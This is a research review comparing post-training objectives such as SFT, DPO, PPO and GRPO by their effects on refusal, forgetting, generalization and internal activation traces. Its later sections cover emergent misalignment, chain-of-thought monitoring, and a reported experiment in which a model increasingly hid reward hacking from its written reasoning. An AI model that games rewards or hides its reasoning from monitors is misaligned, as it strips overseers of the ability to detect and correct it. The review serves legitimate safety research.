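The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found after PPO also occurs with methods that don't use reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained one SFT version of LLaMA-7B separately with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses varied in wording, in meaning and in whether one implied another. The average of the three measures was similar for all methods, but responses became more alike in meaning after every method except ORPO, whose SFT term may have kept the model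 closer to its starting point.

The safety results differed much more. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered when it should have refused, at a sampling temperature of 1. Only PKU-SafeRLHF also supplied training data.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
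| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

The SFT model never saw the safety data, so it is only a baseline. The other four models were trained on the same mixture of general and safety data, and DPO and PPO did far better than KTO and ORPO on requests from new sources. A lower learning rate can't explain why ORPO trailed DPO, because ORPO's was eight times as high. KTO had the same learning rate as DPO but five times the $\beta$, which should hold the model closer to its reference and could account for part of the gap between KTO and DPO. Each method was run only once, on the same rather old model.

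In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much safety a model loses when developers train it on harmless material such as math problems. They used the same LoRA settings and learning rate for six methods: SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and two kinds of SFT with altered prompts. One of these last two, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts so that the model won't learn to produce it unasked.

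After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally vulnerable to prompts designed to talk them out of refusing. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, vulnerability had risen most after SFT and DPO and least after ORPO. Similarly, in personality tests, enough training on GSM8K with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting made a Llama model agree more often with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements, but training with ORPO or SFT with a KL penalty did not.

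The comparison is imperfect because the DPO and ORPO pairs included unsafe responses as rejected examples, which plain SFT never saw. Another possible confound is that ORPO changed the model less overall. After 800,000 tokens, its GSM8K accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, while their attack success rates were similar (8.7% and 9.3%). The averages over all training lengths are also less clear than the trends. On GSM8K, SFT with a KL penalty had the highest average attack success rate of all six methods, and on the other three datasets the differences were within the margin of error.

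The comparison between DPO and ORPO is more informative. Both trained on unsafe responses, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' formulation, the two losses differ mainly in ORPO's added SFT term. That term may have limited the drift.

### Could behavior alone reveal the objective?

To identify a model's preference objective from its answers alone, an investigator would need a habit that accompanies the objective across datasets and base models. Answer length depends on the data as well as the objective. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO models were often wordier than the SFT model and that the PPO model was more concise, but an earlier PPO model trained without the safety data tended to ramble. Writing out the reasoning, which Ivison and colleagues saw after PPO, is also ambiguous because SFT on worked solutions teaches it directly. Low variety could come from PPO, DPO or KTO, or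 from training on another model's answers.

Safety is an even less reliable clue to a model's training objective. ORPO gave the weakest protection of the four preference methods in Janiak and colleagues' study, but the strongest of six in part of Vennemeyer and colleagues' study. These results don't contradict each other, because one study trained the models to refuse and the other measured how well refusal survived unrelated training. But they don't let us infer from a model's unusual safety whether it was trained with ORPO.

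Vennemeyer and colleagues plotted math accuracy against vulnerability for five models from three families, and their plot is the most encouraging evidence that a model's training objective can be recognized from its behavior. After 25,000 tokens of training, the points group by model, but after 400,000 they begin to group by objective. Longer training may therefore make the objective easier to recognize. However, every model in the plot trained on the same math problems with the same settings, and the researchers didn't test whether they could use the groups to identify a new model's objective.

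Someone who also had the starting checkpoint and the preference pairs could learn more from a model's behavior. They could train copies of the checkpoint with each candidate objective, measure how far the stances, formatting and variety moved, and see which copy came closest to the model. Without the checkpoint and the pairs, behavior gives better clues to the training data than to the loss.

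## Do the differences come from the objective, or from the data and the sampling?

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, researchers can vary each while holding the other fixed and compare how much the models change. Ivison and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test, since changing the dataset moved DPO's average score much more than switching from DPO to PPO did. The comparison is slightly unfair because the best and worst of 14 datasets will usually be further apart than two methods are, but the difference is so large that the data probably did matter more.

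PPO and DPO also differ in where their responses come from, so a full test has to separate the effects of the loss, the content of the data, and whether the model being trained generated the responses. Most experiments that try to do this measure behavior, especially how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks and how much of its earlier ability it loses.

### The claim that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes

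Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. In one, a card game, the model combined four numbers to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed walking directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones such as "slightly left".

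They gave the model a first round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal amounts of compute. The table gives the scores under the changed rules. (For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that the model got right.)

| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
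| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

PPO raised every score and SFT lowered every score. The SFT model's navigation score collapsed, probably because the model kept giving compass directions, which are never correct under the new rule.

But the two kinds of training differed in much more than the loss. The SFT model imitated fixed solutions, while the PPO model wrote its own, received feedback from a checking program and tried again. In the text version of the card game, PPO gained 6.0 points under the new rule when the program checked up to ten attempts, but only 0.5 points when it checked one. Part of PPO's advantage therefore came from this feedback loop, which isn't part of the PPO objective.

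The result also depends on how much SFT the model has had. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated these tasks and tested many checkpoints. Scores under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then fell, even as scores under the training rules kept rising. PPO recovered much of the loss but generally didn't exceed the early peak. In their main run, PPO helped only when it started from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200.

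They found a similar pattern in a broader experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average on six benchmarks outside math was 55.3 at the best SFT checkpoint, 51.1 at the end of SFT, and 54.6 after reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the unfamiliar tasks, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a bit too high, so reinforcement learning may really have matched the peak. Even so, a comparison that starts from one late SFT checkpoint will understate how well SFT can do.

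### How much of the gap can better SFT data close?

In 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues replied in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT had been given too little data from the wrong source. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 math problems with GRPO, sampling eight solutions per problem. They also ran SFT on the same problems, using solutions written by either the larger Qwen3-14B or the GRPO-trained model. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks outside math.

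| Training | Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| GRPO | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 15,600 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's solutions | about 14,500 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the GRPO model's solutions | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the GRPO model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

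With the larger datasets, changing the source of the solutions moved the SFT score by 7 points, while replacing GRPO with SFT on the GRPO model's solutions moved the score by 0.1. The mixture's lead over GRPO is only about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model once, so their claim that SFT can do better than reinforcement learning is not established. Their evidence that SFT can do about as well is much stronger, and a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gave similar results.

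The larger datasets also included about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers. SFT makes such a solution more likely, while GRPO makes it less likely, or ignores it if the whole group failed. The two objectives therefore had opposite effects on many of these solutions, but the models still scored the same, perhaps partly because most of the solutions contained good reasoning. Two other models graded a sample and judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases.

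However, the best SFT runs used data written by a model that GRPO had trained. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a model could have learned the same thing through SFT alone.

Some of the gap may also come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the GRPO model scored 45.7%. The model trained on the smaller set of Qwen3-14B solutions scored 1.1%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so the scoring program presumably couldn't read most of its answers. This test and a variant of it account for about 70% of the total gap between those two models.

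### Separating the source of the answers from the loss

Experiments on forgetting separate these factors better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, then measured how much worse it had become at older abilities such as common sense and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. This largely avoids the learning-rate problem in the weight comparisons. Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss of old abilities, while models trained with SFT lost more of them as they got better at the new task.

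To find out why, they trained the model on the science questions with four objectives:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers from outside | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own current answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

1–0 REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning method that gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. Each update is therefore an SFT step on correct answers that the model has just written. It forgot about as little as GRPO did, while SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Where the answers came from mattered more than whether the loss also pushed down wrong ones. (This was one task and one small model, and SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so they may have taught it little about its own mistakes.)

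*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with four models and three tasks. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points, with the change in accuracy on the new task first and the average change on other tasks second.

| New task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
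| General knowledge | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot far less than SFT, so the protection of old abilities can't come from GRPO's way of comparing answers within a group. The KL penalty doesn't seem to matter much either, since removing it from GRPO made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

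In the most informative experiment, the researchers sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them for two epochs. This still caused a lot of forgetting. After training on general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 for SFT on a larger model's answers and 0.5 for GRPO. But when the researchers sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT reached similar or better accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

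Both versions used the same loss and trained on the model's own answers, but in one the model had written them more recently. Forgetting therefore can't be a property of the SFT loss alone. Freshness may not fully explain the difference, because sampling again also gives the model new answers instead of repeating the old ones. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of solutions worked less well than using the same compute on different ones. Sampling two sets of answers from the starting model and training on each for one epoch would show whether freshness or variety matters more.

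Some evidence suggests that model internals also depend on the source of the data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, SFT on a model's own filtered answers changed as few weights as reinforcement learning typically does. So if PPO and GRPO models share an internal mark, SFT on fresh answers or online DPO might leave it too. In that case, finding the mark would show how the developers collected the responses, but not which loss they used.

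### Does on-policy training forget less because it stays close to the original model?

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's outputs. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct answer B 30% of the time, and gives correct answer C 10% of the time. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives B 75% and C 25%. They prove that the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any policy that is always correct. Here the divergence is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to this policy.

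SFT's target is the distribution of answers in its dataset. If every example gives answer C, the target is C 100% of the time, with a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If 75% of the examples give B and 25% give C, SFT has the same target as reinforcement learning.

They tested this idea on a small image network. The network learned to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, and they measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. SFT on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning.

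In this small network, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, quotes the 96% figure.

Shenfeld and colleagues rejected activation change as a predictor of forgetting because the relationship between the two was different for each objective. This could mean that activations carry some information about the training method that the amount of forgetting doesn't. But the methods also trained on different answers, so the difference could again come from the data.

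One problem with the KL account is that its proof concerns the divergence of the trained model from the starting model, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$, while the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$. The two can differ greatly. In the example above, the reverse divergence is infinite for any policy that is always correct, because the starting model sometimes gives wrong answers and such a policy never does.

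The relationship was also weaker in Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' circuit study, the reinforcement learning model kept more of its original attention heads despite having a larger KL divergence.

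Chen, Razin and colleagues suggest a different explanation based on the shape of the model's distribution. SFT minimizes $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi]$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, which heavily penalizes a model for missing any answer the ideal policy would give. Reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which mainly penalizes it for giving answers the ideal policy wouldn't.

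One simulation compared reinforcement learning and SFT using bell curves, with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. When it had two, reinforcement learning could move the second peak to the new task and leave the first almost unchanged, while SFT took some probability away from the old peak. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Its advantage may therefore depend on the starting model as much as on the method.

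### Activations can reveal the topic of the training data

The content of the training data can leave a trace much more specific than the amount of forgetting. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice.

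The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is a passage, $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is 10,000. They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name the token a vector represents. For one baking model, the top words included "culinary". Adding the vector to the model's activations as it wrote produced text much like the training data.

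An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to guess what each model had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the clues managed this for only 39%, even with 50 questions. (The paper calls what the agent identifies the "finetuning objective", but this means the subject or behavior, not the loss.)

The trace seems to be a kind of overfitting. The examples in a narrow dataset all have something in common, so the model can lower its loss by always representing it, even on unrelated text. Removing the direction $\bar\delta_j$ made the models worse at predicting their training documents, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

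Mixing in other data largely removed the trace. Adding even one ordinary passage for every ten training documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, which is the grade for naming only the general subject. Mixing also made it harder for some models, especially Llama-3.2-1B, to learn the false facts. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

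This matters for finding fingerprints because many comparisons of objectives use narrow data, such as math problems, function calls or toxic text. If an SFT model and a DPO model differ after training on different narrow examples, the difference may reflect only the subject of the examples, not the loss.

DPO alone did not reliably hide the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues planted, although it might in principle leave a weaker trace of the subject than SFT does. Both responses in a pair usually concern the same subject, so what they share largely cancels in the gradient. Mixing the quirk data into a broad DPO dataset usually did hide the quirks, which fits the results on mixing.

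### Does bad training data activate the same features under SFT and reinforcement learning?

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning on several synthetic datasets and after reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

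"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehavior most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. If this feature becomes stronger after both SFT and reinforcement learning, it is a good warning sign of bad training data but can't be used to distinguish the two methods. Measuring it in SFT and reinforcement learning models with the same level of misbehavior would test this.

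*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Changing a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model to nearly normal behavior.

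The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses derived from the same content did. If an experiment matches only the subject of the data between two objectives, a difference in format could therefore look like an effect of the loss. This is a risk when comparing SFT with DPO, because the two need examples in different formats.

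### Do human and AI labels leave different traces?

RLHF and RLAIF can use the same loss and differ only in their labels. In the simplest case, people and an AI model label the same pairs of responses, and developers train one model on each set of labels with DPO. At the first step, every pair has the same weight, and reversing a pair's label reverses its gradient.

Suppose the pairs' gradients are equally long and unrelated to one another. If the labelers agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the cosine similarity between the two updates is about $2a - 1$, which is 0.5 at 75% agreement and 0.8 at 90%. In practice the pairs have a lot in common, since clear and accurate answers tend to win under either kind of label. Random disagreements then mostly cancel out, so the two updates point in a similar direction but one is shorter.

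Systematic disagreements between AI and human labelers, by contrast, could leave a recognizable trace in a model trained with RLAIF. For example, if the AI labeler prefers longer answers than people do, its disagreements will fall mainly on pairs that differ in length, and they will push the model toward long answers at every step. But the trace would reflect that labeler's preferences, and an AI labeler with different preferences might leave a different one.

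A useful comparison of the models' internals would therefore need several AI labelers and several groups of people, all judging the same responses. Comparing a model trained on Ouyang and colleagues' human rankings with one trained on UltraFeedback would not be enough, because the prompts and responses differ as well as the labels.

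## What do the differences imply for choosing an objective?

Post-training usually runs in stages, so developers have to choose a sequence of objectives. The Allen Institute for AI has published two such sequences in detail, with its reasons for them, for Tulu 3 and the later Olmo 3 models.

### Why Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 use three stages

Both projects run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks with checkable answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses each stage for a different purpose. SFT teaches a broad range of skills from about 939,000 prompts. DPO then trains on pairs of responses, some of which include a response from the SFT model. RLVR improves skills that a program can check, such as math and following precise instructions.

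Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO mainly because it was simpler and cheaper to experiment with. They also compared several losses on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT checkpoint:

| Training | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so that long answers don't dominate the margin:

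$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

It was the only loss that improved on the starting checkpoint, but it also had the most attempts. Its scores spanned 10.5 points, while the best runs of the four losses were within 4.4 points of each other. Training for one epoch instead of three raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3 with the other settings unchanged. Ordinary DPO ran only for three epochs, so a shorter run might have raised its score too.

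The final Tulu 3 models were trained with the length-normalized DPO loss. The internal changes that Chen et al. and Mukherjee et al. measured in Tulu 3's DPO stage therefore come from this variant, not from standard DPO.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for putting DPO before reinforcement learning. They argue that contrasting better and worse answers improves the model's reasoning beyond what SFT can achieve and prepares it for reinforcement learning. They report gains at every training stage of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they also chose preference pairs that encourage short answers, and the model stayed concise during RLVR.

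According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint because this improved math and code without making its answers longer. A third version, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO. Comparing it with the other two could show what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model's internals, although the training data also differ.

The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, another open model, as going through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. None of these sequences is evidence that its order is best, since a fair test would run the same stages in different orders and tune each one.

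### SFT followed by reinforcement learning, against mixed methods

Several of the researchers who have tried combining SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage reported better results than from running one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that faulty SFT baselines explained much of this advantage.

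One fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, a bug gave it the gradients from only the first piece. The second fault was in another library, OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one.

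Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with worked solutions. Fixing the optimizer bug alone raised the SFT model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both bugs raised it to 54.0. A third baseline had been run with poor settings, including a learning rate ten times lower than the one other studies used. Better settings raised its score by 5.5 points, which cut the mixed method's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1.

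| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

(The scores are averages over six math tests for Qwen and five for Llama.)

Limozin and colleagues attribute the large gap on Llama to how often the model solves a problem during training. After SFT, the model already earned about 60% of the possible reward at the first reinforcement learning step. With the two mixed methods they reran, it started near zero, so it had few successes to learn from.

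The correction doesn't prove that separate stages are always better. One mixed method still had the highest score on three tests outside math, with 62.5 against 59.9 for SFT followed by GRPO. Limozin and colleagues also took most of the mixed methods' Qwen scores from the original papers, and they didn't try adding a mixed stage after a properly trained SFT model.

Most comparisons of objectives include an SFT model, and a bug that affects only that model can look exactly like an effect of the loss. The same bug could create a false internal signature, because a model trained on a fraction of each batch will have different weights and activations. Repeating the run with a new seed wouldn't reveal the bug, since every run would have it. Limozin and colleagues found it by running the same recipe in separately written software.

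### Skill, earlier abilities and refusal

Tulu 3's scores after each stage give some guidance on the first three aims a developer might have, which are skill on the target task, keeping earlier abilities, and reliable refusal:

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, overall average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
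| 70B, overall average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B, overall average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B, safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

No stage is consistently the most useful for improving skill. DPO produced nearly all of the improvement in math at the two smaller sizes, but at 405 billion parameters it lowered the MATH score, and RLVR raised it by 7.4 points. Li's controlled study of algorithms also found that the best objective changed with model size. Published rankings can therefore help a developer decide what to try, but they can't replace testing.

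Preserving a model's earlier abilities seems to depend more on training it on its own fresh answers than on the choice of loss, because models trained with SFT on such answers lost about as little as those trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues found a related benefit for DPO, which produced higher average scores when the preference pairs included the SFT model's own answers.

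In Limozin and colleagues' tests outside math, the model's average score rose from 52.4 after SFT to 59.9 after reinforcement learning. About 70% of that rise came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, on which the SFT model scored 24.6%, no better than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from the model finishing more answers rather than from reinforcement learning restoring abilities, because the tests cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and GRPO shortened the model's solutions from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during training.

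In the table, safety fell after DPO at all three sizes, even as the overall average rose. The data could be responsible, because about 12% of the SFT prompts concerned safety or other requests the model should decline, while the final preference mix had no separate safety set. When Janiak and colleagues included safety data, DPO made an SFT model much safer. Developers should therefore include refusal examples in the later stages too. They should also measure harmful compliance and false refusals separately after each stage, since ORPO's strong refusals in Nguyen and colleagues' study came with a trade-off.

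### Written reasoning that stays readable

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. It works only if the monitored model needs to write down the relevant reasoning and doesn't disguise it.

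OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses a proxy for each of these conditions. The first is how well a model solves problems without a written chain of thought. The second is controllability, which is how well it can change its written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. The findings differ by stage:

- In pretraining, lower perplexity (better prediction of the next token) improves reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the architecture do too.
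- In post-training, reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make the chain of thought more controllable.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in pre-release tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

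OpenAI didn't include DPO or other offline losses among the factors it studied. The result on model-generated data may still apply to them, since Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 used such data for SFT and DPO. If so, the source of the responses would again matter, whichever loss the developers used.

The effect of reinforcement learning isn't consistent either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that controllability fell more than tenfold while an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model trained on math. That model had never been through SFT or DPO and was rewarded for correct answers. A model rewarded for following instructions might learn to follow them in its chain of thought too, which could explain the different results. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR could make reasoning easier to monitor, but that very hard tasks brought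 almost no gain and longer training contexts could reduce it. So knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict whether a model's reasoning will be readable.

### What developers can act on now

The most useful advice concerns how to compare objectives. Lambert and colleagues' tests of two preference datasets at 70 billion parameters show why the learning rate matters:

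| Learning rate | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The first dataset wins at the higher learning rate and the second at the lower one, and the same could easily happen with two losses. Developers who want to isolate the effect of a loss should compare losses at the same learning rate, preferably at several rates. Those who want the best model should give each loss the same number of tuning runs. A new base model also needs new tuning, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tulu 3 recipe for Llama 3.1.

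Reruns matter most for narrow tests. Across three seeds, the scores of Limozin and colleagues' SFT model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the six-test math average but 2.9 points on GPQA, so a single run could give a misleading result on a test like GPQA.

Developers should also audit the finished model instead of inferring its properties from how it was trained. Outside auditors have little choice, because a model's training history is hard to recover. *WildTrace* tested 12 methods for detecting whether a particular example was in a model's post-training data. The best had an average AUC of 0.529, meaning it ranked a training example above an unused one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If developers keep the checkpoint from each training stage, auditors can find out when a problem first appeared.

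The evidence doesn't yet support choosing a loss for its internal signature. For example, Sinha and colleagues' study found preferences easier to decode from activations after KTO training, but this may have been due to the training data rather than the loss, and nobody has shown that KTO makes a model easier to audit.

### Should developers train models to be readable?

Developers could instead design an objective specifically for readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a given prompt is

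$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, the mutual information is one bit when you can always predict the answer from its reasoning, and zero when the reasoning is the same for both answers.

This objective improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor. In models without such damage, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. The probe result suggests that training can make a model's internals more readable as well as its text. Such training seems worth trying because, if better pretraining makes models harder to monitor by default, avoiding harmful training pressure won't be enough to keep them readable.

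The main argument against optimizing for readability is that a model may learn to look readable without being so. For example, a model could raise mutual information by announcing its answer early without explaining why it chose it. Google found a related problem in a small experiment that put direct training pressure on the chain of thought, according to a Gemini 4 safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The experiment tracked reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the task. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

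Such pressure may not always do much damage. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring. OpenAI still has a policy against directly optimizing its frontier models' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding only the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

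Bakker and Anwar's method doesn't train against a monitor, so it avoids the most obvious incentive to deceive one. It is a reasonable candidate for research, but its success on monitors and probes isn't yet enough reason to use it in a production model. A more convincing test would repeat Google's experiment with their objective and check whether the share of unmentioned hacks falls, using hacks that researchers can verify from the model's actions alone.
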